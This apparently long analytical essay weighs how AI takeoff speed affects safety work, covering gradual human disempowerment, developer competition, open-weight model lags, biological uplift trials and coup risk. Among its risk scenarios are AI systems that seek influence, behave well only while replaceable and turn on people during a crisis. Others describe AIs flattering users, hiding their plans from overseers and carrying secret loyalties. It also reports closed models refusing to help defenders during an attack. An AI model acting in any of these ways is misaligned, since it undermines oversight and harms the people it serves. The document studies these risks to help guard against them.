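Damage to the ozone layer passed this test well. Scientists measured the hole over Antarctica and traced it to a family of industrial chemicals. Governments could restrict those chemicals because manufacturers had substitutes, and the ozone layer has since begun to recover.

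A safety project achieves little if all the answers would have been yes without it, because people would solve the problem anyway. It also achieves little if one answer will stay no whatever anyone does. It has the most leverage where it can change an answer from no to yes.

### Success by the wrong measure

Christiano describes two failures in *What failure looks like*, one slow and one that ends in a sudden breakdown. In the slow failure, which he calls "going out with a whimper", AI gets steadily better at achieving what people can measure, while people gradually lose what they really want.

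Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign can try thousands of ways to persuade Bob to vote for Alice and keep those that work. It can't use the same method to help Bob decide whether voting for her would bring about the society he wants, because it can't quickly measure whether it has succeeded. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between how well people can pursue the two kinds of goal, until the easily measured ones determine society's direction.

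For example, an agency that decides claims for disability benefits might hand the decisions to an AI system, which it trains and judges by how satisfied claimants say they are.

| | Human caseworkers | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 90% | 80% |
| Satisfied claimants after a correct decision | 80% | 90% |
| Satisfied claimants after a wrong decision | 20% | 70% |
| Satisfied claimants overall | 74% | 86% |

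The agency now makes twice as many mistakes, but satisfaction has risen by 12 percentage points. The whole rise comes from claimants who were satisfied with a wrong decision.

At this stage the harm is easy to find. If experienced caseworkers rechecked 400 decisions chosen at random, they could usually estimate the error rate to within about four percentage points. They could also identify the cause, since the agency knows what it trained the system to do. Christiano expects people to cope for a while by noticing such problems, improving the measures and banning the worst abuses. But he thinks the job will eventually become too complex for human reasoning. If the agency then automates the audits and judges the auditing system by how satisfied ministers are with its reports, it will have the same problem again.

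People have less motive to act from the start. A minister could order an audit but gets credit for the satisfaction score, and the claimants who would gain most from an audit don't know that the agency has wronged them.

How hard the change is to reverse depends on how many human workers are left. If the agency kept a tenth of its caseworkers and could double their number each year, restoring the old workforce would take about 3.3 years. If it kept one in a hundred, it would take about 6.6 years. For the whole economy, Christiano told AXRP that "the ship has sailed" once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers. AIs that didn't want to go back would then be doing almost all the work, and together they could stop people from trying.

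Some evidence suggests that satisfaction scores can reward this kind of harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for ones that could distort users' beliefs, lead them to hand over moral judgements, or get them to act against their own values. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users sent personal messages that the AI had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

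Severe cases were rare, at fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But if each of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users had one conversation a week, a rate of one in a thousand would mean 800,000 severe cases a week. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because they rarely knew what users did next. The share of rated conversations that were risky seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the AI, the users or the mix of people giving ratings had changed.

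An obvious remedy is to check outcomes that users don't rate, as an audit or a study like this one does. This can reveal the harm and help identify its cause, but it doesn't give a company a commercial reason to stop giving answers its customers like.

### Systems that seek influence

The other failure Christiano describes, "going out with a bang", involves AI systems that try to expand their own influence. Training favors systems that score well, and a system seeking influence would try to score well because developers give more work to successful systems. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems, but he finds it very plausible that it would do so by default. At first they would be useful and look harmless, perhaps earning money for their owners or giving good policy advice.

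People would discover the problem too late to recover. During a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, some automated systems would fail and cause others to fail. Systems that had behaved well because people could replace them would no longer have that incentive, and would give more weight to who held power after the crisis.

A simple model shows why the danger could be hard to see beforehand. Suppose each system that fails causes *R* others to fail on average. As long as *R* is below 1, a single failure leads on average to a total of

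1 / (1 − *R*)

failures. That is 2 failures if *R* is 0.5, and 10 if *R* is 0.9. If *R* is above 1, the failures can keep spreading until there is little left to fail. A society that relied more and more on AI might therefore see only modest incidents until it was close to the threshold. The model also shows that partial protection can help a lot, since lowering *R* from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the expected damage.

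Christiano worries that people won't pay for protection without a clear warning, and that if they are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one. This complicates the hope of learning from weaker systems, because developers who fix small failures promptly leave everyone else with less reason to prepare for a large one.

The natural remedy is to depend less on systems that could fail together. Hospitals and power companies could keep manual procedures and practise using them, and governments could avoid running every service on one developer's models. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that humanity has historically been resilient because it has many parts that don't all fail in the same way. Hundreds of AI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which suggests that they may lack this variety.

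This remedy lowers the chance of a disaster that people can't reverse, but organizations may lack a motive to adopt it, because a hospital that keeps backup staff has to pay them every year while its competitors save the money. It also does little about the influence-seeking itself, which may be one of the hidden flaws that tests miss. A commenter on Christiano's essay added that any effective army would by then consist of robots, so AI systems in conflict with people would have military force that people couldn't overcome.

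### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could lose control even if no AI wanted influence. In its account, economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems can't run without human work. The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society that runs without human work.

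Labour's share of US GDP has been about 60% for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. People can buy what they want mainly because other people want their work. If AI does that work more cheaply, most money no longer goes to workers, and businesses have less reason to produce what workers need. A company that insists on human oversight may then lose out to a competitor that doesn't.

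States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and some of those people can refuse orders. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Wiblin in August 2025, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to *rentier states*, which are funded by income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens.

Culture has had a similar safeguard, because ideas that badly harmed the communities holding them tended to disappear when those communities failed. If AI systems can create ideas and pass them on to one another, an idea could keep spreading no matter how much it harmed people.

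Kulveit and colleagues expect these systems to reinforce each other's failures rather than keep each other in check. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which lets them replace more. Making up for lost wages with regular government payments can also backfire, because people come to depend on the state just as it stops needing them. In the benefits agency, claimants could still complain about wrong decisions, but AI companies would now fund the agency, so its ministers would have less to fear from ignoring claimants.

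Meanwhile, people might be getting richer. Suppose that people direct 90% of an economy and that this part grows by 5% a year, while the part that AI systems effectively direct grows by 30%. After 20 years, the part that people direct would be about 2.7 times its original size, but its share of the economy would have fallen to about 11%. Duvenaud expects a long, comfortable period like this. He thinks the frightening period comes later, when the machine economy has doubled so often that people have to compete with it for land or energy.

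People could miss the problem if they looked only at incomes, and even those who noticed it might not know whom to hold responsible. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points out that no single agent or defining event causes this kind of failure. No one is clearly in charge of preventing it either, because humanity as a whole has no defined centre of authority, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* notes.

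People who lost their influence could still recover if they kept some realistic way to regain it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls disempowerment permanent only when no such way remains.

### Would everyone really lose power?

Critics accept much of this account but doubt its conclusion. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, argues that the convincing versions of the account either require misaligned AI or leave a small group of people in power. People would stop earning wages, but some would still own the companies and machines. If AI systems own nothing, all income goes to human owners, who could have AI invest it for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition from new copies might push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything above that. The share under human direction in the example above would then not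 need to fall, although very few people might be directing it.

Duvenaud replies that owners can lose control of an economy they don't understand. England's aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but they mostly missed out on the new wealth. He admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people wouldn't keep some small income forever. The aristocrats also lost their position to other people, so their example shows that ownership may not protect today's owners, but it doesn't show that everyone could lose power at once.

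Another question in the notes is how the few dozen people who lead the most powerful states and AI companies would lose control if truthful AI advisers were warning them about it. Kulveit and colleagues think competition could force these leaders to give up control, because those who give AI more authority may outperform those who don't. Leaders who rely on AI to write laws and judge their effects may be left with little to decide. But a handful of leaders might be able to agree to stop, as the critic points out. The estimate in the notes is that scenarios in which all people lose power despite aligned AI are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

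Duvenaud is much more worried and puts the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70–80%. The two estimates are not directly comparable, because in the future he thinks most likely, gradual disempowerment is only partly complete when people lose control through failed alignment or a faster AI takeover. Slow disempowerment may matter most because it makes those other disasters harder to resist.

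According to the notes, handing decisions to AI isn't bad in itself, because people are often selfish or incompetent and aligned AI might serve their interests better than they do. This seems right for the benefits agency if the AI makes fewer mistakes than the caseworkers did. That is a reason to protect people's ability to check and overrule AI rather than to insist that people make every decision.

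The critic also wrote the strongest opposing argument they could and found it more convincing than expected. In this version, AI is slightly misaligned but doesn't seek power, and hundreds of companies compete to sell it. People buy AI that flatters them and plays down distant dangers. They adopt attitudes that justify what they are doing, such as not caring what happens in 20 years. Sensible people still invest carefully, but there are fewer and fewer of them. Most people no longer want to know what is happening, so nobody needs to hide it.

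Sociologists might object that societies resist losing control. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing only feedback that makes the problem worse, when people also organise, governments change course, and technologies develop in ways their inventors didn't expect. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could alone cause major social conflict before such AI exists.

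Resistance makes a smooth loss of human control less likely, but it doesn't always help. Christiano expects popular reform movements that mostly aim at the wrong things. Duvenaud expects politicians to promise to protect jobs without a policy that could do it. He also fears that governments facing millions of unemployed protesters would restrict the freedom to protest.

### Remedies, and whether they can wait

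Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring and strengthening human influence, limiting AI's influence, and studying how a whole society of people and AI systems could stay aligned with human interests. They also write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment.

Measurement is the most developed of these. Governments could track the share of GDP that AI produces, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how hard it is for people to understand laws. The study of Claude conversations shows that researchers can measure something similar for individuals. But measuring a trend doesn't give anyone a motive to act on it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario in which governments keep rushing to help visibly collapsing industries while people's economic role slowly erodes.

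Limits on AI, such as rules that a person must approve critical decisions, would give people more power to act. But the more such a rule costs, the more reason companies have to evade it and countries to drop it. Suppose two countries' economies start at the same size. If rules hold one country's growth to 10% a year while the other grows by 20%, the first economy will be about 42% as large as the second after ten years. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits to serve mostly as stopgaps unless countries coordinate.

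Taxing AI could replace some of the income people lose to it. *Position* (2026), which proposes a "token tax" on AI, argues that governments should pass such laws before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. It bases this argument on rentier states, where it says most citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia, whose government has used oil money to subsidise its citizens generously while giving them little say in how they are governed. Saudi Arabia is a better warning about gradual disempowerment, because a tax on AI could also keep people comfortable without keeping them in control.

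Stronger democratic institutions would address the question of power more directly. Kulveit and colleagues suggest faster and more representative ways of making decisions, and AI delegates that argue for individual people's interests. These ideas are largely untested, and nobody knows whether a delegate would keep representing a person faithfully if it also shaped that person's views.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues for leaving most of this work until later, because a slow problem gives people time to understand it and they will have powerful AI to help. The prospect of better-equipped researchers also counts against early effort in other work on gradual takeoff. Duvenaud, however, thinks institutions have to improve before people lose their real power.

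Both views are probably right, but about different questions. Later researchers will be much better at identifying causes and may find easier ways to measure influence. But they can't easily restore a government's motive to listen to its citizens once it has gone. That favours early work on voting rights, courts and public access to information, while governments still need their citizens.

### Which dangers people would want to stop

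A gradual takeoff gives institutions more warning and more help from AI, but Forethought thinks these are most useful for challenges that nearly everyone would want to solve if they saw them coming. It ranks catastrophic risks such as pandemics and war first, followed by concentration of power, damage to public knowledge, and corruption of human values. The table applies the four questions to this ranking. The answers are rough judgements that don't come from Forethought.

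| Challenge | Visible early? | Clear cause? | Power and motive? | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemics and war | Often | Often | Strong motive, though rivals may not cooperate | Only if enough people and institutions survive |
| Concentration of power | Partly, since each step may look lawful | Usually | Most people have the motive, but those gaining power don't | Hard once a group is entrenched |
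| Damage to public knowledge | Poorly, because it weakens people's ability to notice | Hard to separate from politics and older media | Weak, because many people like what misleads them | Slowly |
| Corruption of values | Hardly, because people approve of their new values | Disputed | Very weak | Only if people want their old values back |

Most slow losses of control belong in the lower half of the table. For example, if AI flatters people until they prefer flattery to the truth, more time may only let that preference spread.

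Extra work on preventing a slow loss of human control could still be worthwhile. If a gradual takeoff draws many people into safety work, most will probably go to the dangers everyone wants to stop, so an additional person may add more by working on public knowledge or values. Duvenaud considers work on aligning civilisation even more neglected, relative to its importance, than ordinary alignment research, but also much harder to make progress on.

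Improving the future matters only if people survive to enjoy it, so Forethought multiplies the value of an improvement by the chance of avoiding an AI takeover. In the earlier worked example, that chance is 85% in a gradual takeoff and 40% in a fast one, which makes the same improvement worth about 2.1 times as much in the gradual case. Forethought isn't sure whether such improvements are easier or harder to achieve when powerful AI arrives later. But on these numbers, work to keep people in control would have more leverage in a gradual takeoff even if it achieved only half as much there.

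## Competition, misuse and concentration of power

A gradual takeoff also gives more companies and governments time to build powerful AI. If the leader's rivals are six months behind, a two-month takeoff ends before they reach the level at which it began. In a three-year takeoff, they would have time to make most of the same progress before it ended. Governments that saw AI transforming their economies would also have time to start their own programmes.

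Several developers are already close behind the leaders. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download, with the best closed models available to the public. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mistral, a French company, released the weights of its Large 4 model in the same week as Moonshot, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

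Trailing developers could fall further behind if the leaders keep their best models private and use them to speed up research. But if the gaps stay about as large as they are now, a takeoff lasting years would involve many developers in several countries.

### When developers cut corners

A careful developer gives up some performance or time for safety. It might use computing power for monitoring, have its model refuse some profitable requests, or accept a three-month delay for tests. Whether a company can bear these losses depends partly on its rivals.

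Suppose two equally good developers share a market worth 100 units. If only one cuts corners, it takes 20 units of business from the other. Each developer that cuts corners also adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. The catastrophe would cost each of them 150 units, so the added risk costs each of them 15 units on average.

| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 15, B gets 55 |
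| A cuts corners | A gets 55, B gets 15 | A gets 20, B gets 20 |

Whatever B does, A gets 5 units more by cutting corners, and the same is true of B. So both cut corners and get 20 each, although they would have got 50 each by being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A developer in this example cuts corners whenever the business it would win is worth more than the extra risk to itself. If researchers made safety cheap enough to reduce that business from 20 units to 10, both developers would do better by being careful, without any law or agreement. If it fell only to 16, both would still cut corners. A fine of more than 5 units for cutting corners would also be enough to make them careful, even if the business stayed at 20.

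Evidence about the danger also affects developers' choices. A developer that thinks carelessness adds only 5 percentage points of risk will weigh its gain against an expected loss of 7.5 units instead of 15, so it may cut corners even for a small gain. Since developers count only their own losses, a risk that seems worthwhile to them may be far too high for everyone else.

One advantage of a gradual takeoff is that developers face the same choice many times. Suppose each developer is careful until the other cuts corners, and then cuts corners for good. A developer that cuts corners first gains 5 extra units once but loses 30 in every later round. Being careful is the better choice as long as each round has at least a one-in-seven chance of leading to another. But this works only if the developers can see what their rivals are doing, and it fails when one of them expects its next model to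 be decisive.

Competition has already led Anthropic to drop its unconditional promise to pause. Companies will probably fund cheaper ways to make AI follow instructions, because customers want that. Extra safety work can achieve more by making it cheaper to protect against faults that customers don't notice, so that companies could adopt those protections voluntarily. It can also help design inspections that legislators and treaty negotiators could use to bind every competitor. Governments may want to restrain foreign rivals, but they also fear falling behind them, so ordinary politics probably won't produce enforceable rules by itself.

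### Aligned AI has to keep up

Having several advanced systems also makes the alignment problem harder in one respect. In a fast takeoff, a single aligned system might be enough if it could stop anyone from building a dangerous one. Its strongest opponents would be people. In a gradual takeoff, some of the many advanced systems would probably be misaligned, and aligned systems would have to compete with them for money, computing power and influence while staying safe.

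Suppose a careful developer starts six months ahead of a careless one. If safety work slows its progress by 10%, it loses a tenth of a month of its lead every month, so the lead lasts five years. If safety work slows it by 50%, the lead lasts one year. A developer that needs to stay ahead throughout takeoff can therefore slow down by 50% if takeoff lasts a year, but by only 10% if it lasts five.

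This is a strong objection to the idea that a gradual takeoff makes everything easier, but aligned systems don't have to win every contest. If most developers were careful, aligned AI would have most of the computing power and legal backing. It could help people find and shut down misaligned systems before they grew. This would work less well against a system that could do enormous damage while it was still small, perhaps by helping someone release a virus.

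Some safety plans rely on a single leading system and others rely on many systems, but a real takeoff may not suit either kind of plan. Reducing the cost of alignment would help whether there is one leading system or many, though the cost has to fall further in a long takeoff. Companies will look for these savings as they improve their products, but they have much less reason to lower the cost of preventing a takeover that may never happen.

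### How dangerous abilities spread

A company that sells access to a closed model can monitor users, block dangerous requests and ban people. It permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights, as the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out. Anyone can then remove the safeguards and run the model on a private computer. So the time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones is roughly the time before a new ability becomes available without safeguards.

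The best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones from January to May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch counts an open-weight model as caught up unless the closed one is significantly better. If the open-weight model has to score higher, the lag grows to six months. The true gap may be larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies don't always release their best models.

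The lag also depends on the ability. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, was about four months behind on short hacking tasks and nearly seven months behind on simulated attacks against whole networks. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3. The Decoder reported that British and American government testers found Kimi K3 well behind the leading American models on offensive hacking, but that its safeguards did nothing to prevent such use.

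Open-weight models can also make up for weaker abilities by being cheaper. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the same money.

### A laboratory test with novices

Biological weapons could kill far more people than most cyberattacks, but making one takes laboratory skill as well as information. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices acquire that skill. In the study, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could search the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind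 and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

Only 4 of the 77 people who had AI (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. But people with AI generally got further through the steps. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, although this difference could be due to chance.

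So few people completed the main sequence that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI. Even if AI had doubled the odds of completion, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues pooled the results for all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn novices into virologists. It is weak evidence about experts, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic still judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. That assessment covers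 a newer model and more capable users, but it doesn't show how a novice with a 2026 model would do in a real laboratory, and there seems to be no published trial of this. A larger repeat of the 2025 trial would give developers better evidence before they decided whether to publish a model's weights.

### When a delay helps defenders

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. Defenders can use that time only if they have access to the leading models, know what to repair, and finish before attackers get similar abilities. If owners repair half of the remaining vulnerable computers each month, about 6% are still vulnerable after a four-month lag. If repairing half takes a year, as it might with old hospital equipment, about 79% are still vulnerable after the same lag.

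On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on a type of encryption that experts had thought even quantum computers couldn't break. According to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), the company had shared drafts with cryptographers and the US government. The attack is impractical because the quantum computer it requires would need more atoms than the observable universe contains.

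Two days later, US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption already in use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the agencies saw no immediate, widespread threat but wanted companies to upgrade their systems before criminals and hostile states had similar AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google supported the agencies in a joint statement. The three companies had a commercial interest in doing so, since their businesses depend on secure computers. But upgrades can't protect data that has already been copied, and Associated Press' *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency also warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

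The preparation time could also shrink. AISI sees no evidence that the acceleration in AI's hacking abilities will slow, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Models Crack ‘Hardest’ UK Cybersecurity Test* (2026). If all developers advanced twice as fast and the gap in ability stayed the same, a four-month lag would shrink to two months.

Restricting AI can hurt defenders as well. When Hugging Face was responding to the attack on its systems, closed models refused to help because of their safeguards, so it used an open-weight GLM model, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. In late July, the White House hinted that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models. Technology companies opposed restrictions on open models in a letter that 235 of them had soon signed. Such a ban might reduce funding for open-weight models, but it wouldn't stop criminals from downloading them.

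Businesses such as banks and software companies will probably do most of the work of defending against cyberattacks, because they lose money when attackers get in. Extra effort would help more if it went to defenders who can't pay for security, such as small hospitals and volunteers who maintain widely used software. AI companies would have to give these defenders early access to the leading models.

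Protection against engineered pandemics has fewer paying customers. Governments would have to require DNA suppliers to screen orders, and would have to pay for early detection and vaccines. Almost everyone wants to prevent a pandemic, but few people make it their main demand of politicians, so a small number of advocates and researchers could make a large difference. Forethought notes that if powerful AI arrives later, there would be more time for such measures but also more years in which people could make a biological weapon. One contributor puts the chance of avoiding pandemics, war and similar catastrophes only slightly lower on the 2045 timeline (95%) than on the 2027 one (97%).

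### Who could seize power

The spread of AI makes misuse easier, but it also makes it harder for one group to dominate everyone else. A company or government whose AI improves enormously in a few months might become too powerful to resist before others noticed. In a slower takeoff, others would have more warning and might have comparable AI of their own.

Forethought defines extreme concentration of power as fewer than 20 people controlling nearly all the world's resources. One contributor estimated the risk of a coup in the United States, assuming it had gained a decisive advantage over every other country. The estimate was about 22% if automation happened by 2027, 10% if by 2035 and 7% if by 2045. The risk falls because a later takeoff is likely to be slower and the world better prepared.

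The table combines the contributor's estimates. The total risk is lower for 2035 than for 2027, but it is slightly higher for 2045 than for 2027 because China is more likely to be dominant on the later dates.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the US dominates | 85% | 55% | 35% |
| Coup risk if it does | 22% | 10% | 7% |
| Resulting risk from the US | 18.7% | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| Chance that China dominates | 10% | 30% | 50% |
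| Risk of extreme concentration if it does | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Resulting risk from China | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| Total | 23.7% | 20.5% | 27.5% |

The contributor's own totals were 24%, 20% and 25%, so the inputs are approximate. These estimates, like the others in Forethought's rough note, are about when AI arrives, so they are only indirect evidence of what a change in takeoff speed would do.

If these estimates are a fair guide to takeoff speed, they count against the claim that a gradual takeoff gives all safety work more leverage. A project that removed a tenth of the American coup risk would lower the overall risk by about 1.9 percentage points on the 2027 timeline and 0.55 on the 2035 one, a ratio of 3.4. But preventing a coup matters only if AI doesn't take over anyway. With the worked example's chances of survival, 40% in a fast takeoff and 85% in a gradual one, the ratio falls to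 1.6. Work against coups would then have more leverage in a gradual takeoff only if the share of the risk it removed was more than 1.6 times as large as in a fast one. That is quite possible, since legislators would have more time to act.

The need for human cooperation has been one of the main protections against coups. Suppose a coup needs the help of 100 officials and soldiers, each with an independent 95% chance of obeying. The chance that all of them obey is 0.6%. If AI replaces 90 of them, the chance that the remaining 10 all obey is about 60%.

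Legislatures and armed forces could preserve some of this protection by requiring several people to approve important uses of AI, and by forbidding military AI that would carry out plainly illegal orders. AI companies would have to let auditors check whether a model secretly served one person. Opposition parties, rival companies and other governments have strong reasons to resist a coup they can see coming, so much of the pressure to adopt such rules may come from ordinary politics. But political pressure can't detect a hidden loyalty inside a model, and few people now know how to look for one. Technical safety researchers could contribute the most by working on detection, particularly before anyone has enough power to refuse an audit.

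Some remedies for misuse could concentrate power further. If governments let only one company build the strongest AI, criminals might find it harder to get, but the company's leaders or the government would find it easier to abuse. Giving several independent organisations access to the strongest models without publishing the weights would limit both dangers, although each organisation would have to keep its copy secure.

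## Arguments and models about how gradual takeoff will be

In the worked example, gradual takeoff had a probability of 70%, so a project had to remove 1.7 times as large a share of the risk in a gradual takeoff as in a fast one to be equally valuable in both. At 50%, it would have to remove four times as large a share. The probability therefore matters, but forecasts address different questions. Some are about whether takeoff will be continuous, others about how long it will last, and others about whether weaker systems will change the world first.

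### Christiano's argument

Christiano's case for gradual takeoff has two premises: a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so somebody usually builds it earlier, and an AI slightly worse than a decisive one would have almost as large an effect on the world. If so, the world will already be changing wildly when the decisive system arrives. He thinks this reasoning has worked very well for past technologies, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

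The prospect of profit is one reason to expect a gradual takeoff. If a company could raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, someone could probably have raised half as much six months earlier, trained an AI that transformed the world without being able to take it over, and made a fortune. Christiano therefore expects big surprises mainly in areas where people have spent little. He attributes the large lead of DeepMind's AlphaGo over earlier Go programs to a large laboratory taking over from individual programmers. He expects companies to have invested trillions of dollars and used up the easy gains by the time AI is decisive. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if research spending leapt from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year.

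In their 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky gave examples of precursors that had much smaller effects than what they led to. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was almost able to, but this was no use to anyone. He argued that small differences in ability can also change what an AI chooses to do. An AI that could hide 95% of its plans would wait because it might be caught, while one that could hide all of them would act. As for the investors, he thought the slightly worse system might not produce the exciting result that persuades a board to spend heavily.

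### Where a jump could come from

Christiano considers the difference between humans and chimpanzees the best argument for a fast takeoff. Their brains are similar, but only humans build nuclear power plants. If an AI just short of the decisive level were like a chimpanzee, it would be of little use, and the next one would transform the world. Christiano replies that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for their ability to do science. He argues that abilities can change abruptly when they aren't being selected for, but developers will be working directly on making AI useful, so its usefulness should improve more gradually.

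Yudkowsky thinks it hardly matters what evolution was selecting for. Minds that evolved to chip handaxes and outwit rivals turned out to be able to master physics and metallurgy, so he concludes that some small changes in design must make minds far more general. Human evolution shows that such a jump is possible, but it is a single case, and Christiano explains it well enough that we shouldn't expect a jump by default.

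AI might also lack one key insight, and finding it could make progress sudden. Yudkowsky's examples of sudden success include nuclear fission, the transformer design behind today's language models, and AlphaFold 2, which predicted protein shapes far better than specialists had expected. Christiano agrees that a single technique often rescues an individual project, but he doubts that this happens much to the best systems in a field, because their developers have already tried the obvious improvements.

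They also disagree about what would happen once AI became general enough to learn almost anything. Christiano argues that if generality is so valuable, designers will accept higher costs or slower systems to get it early, so the first general systems will be weak. Yudkowsky finds this plausible but doesn't think it would give us much more time, because a company could run the same design with 100 times as much computing power. The first general AI might also be superhuman at skills like programming, which early humans had to develop from nothing.

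Self-improvement is the hardest objection to answer. Christiano says that before there is AI that is great at improving itself, there will be AI that is mediocre at it. Yudkowsky replies that feedback loops don't work like that, and again compares AI to a nuclear reactor, where a tiny change in how many neutrons each neutron leads to can have a huge effect. The reaction dies out if each leads to 0.999 others on average, but if each leads to 1.001, the number of neutrons grows about 22,000-fold in 10,000 generations.

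Christiano's own forecast contains a feedback loop too. He imagined AI making the whole field of AI research twice as fast, then doubling its pace again after perhaps six months, and again three months after that. If the intervals kept halving, all the later doublings would happen within 12 months (6 + 3 + 1.5 + …). A takeoff that is gradual in his sense could therefore end with a few extremely fast months. He also thinks a fast takeoff is very likely if people refuse for a long time to use AI for AI research and then suddenly start.

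Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a bet but found little to bet on. Christiano thought it very likely that the world economy would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky thought regulation would make that hard, but his view didn't require any particular result before a catastrophe. Their exchange gives good reasons to take both gradual and sudden takeoff seriously, but little help in choosing a probability.

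### What economic history adds

Output over the past 12,000 years provides limited independent evidence. Kokotajlo applied Christiano's test to it and found two apparent fast takeoffs, both before 3000 BC. The evidence for the earlier one is that output grew so slowly before farming that it would have taken about 45,000 years to double at a constant yearly increase.

There was also a near miss. Output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 and had not doubled in the 1,200 years before that. This case doesn't count, because output had doubled in the 1,200 years ending in 1200. Output then fell, so part of the growth after 1300 was recovery.

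Two cases can't support a probability, but they do count against treating a fast takeoff as something that has no precedent.

### Davidson's three years

Davidson turned the question of how long takeoff will last into a calculation. His slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, set it out in three steps:

1. An AI's ability depends on the computing power and the algorithms used to train it, combined as effective compute.
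2. More capable AI can automate more tasks.
3. Automation attracts investment and speeds up research on chips and algorithms, so effective compute grows faster.

The length of takeoff is then the gap between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do all of them, divided by the speed of crossing it. Davidson measures both in factors of ten of effective compute. His middle estimate of the gap is 3.5 factors of ten, or about 3,000 times as much. The table shows his estimates of the speed.

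| Growth in effective compute (factors of ten per year) | Past decade | During takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| More spending | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Cheaper computing power | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Better algorithms | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.3 |

He expects company budgets and the world's supply of chips to slow the growth of spending, but he expects AI to double the pace of progress in both algorithms and the price of computing. Dividing 3.5 by 1.3 gives 2.7 years, which he rounds to three. In his simulations, automation shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

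The length of takeoff is very sensitive to the size of the gap. If the gap were one order of magnitude and AI crossed two a year, takeoff would last six months. If the gap were eight orders of magnitude and AI crossed 0.5 a year, it would last 16 years.

Comparing human and chimpanzee brains suggests that the gap is small. A human brain has only about three times as many synapses, which for an AI might correspond to ten times as much training compute. The gap may also be small because it is hard to automate a fifth of someone's job when all the tasks depend on one another.

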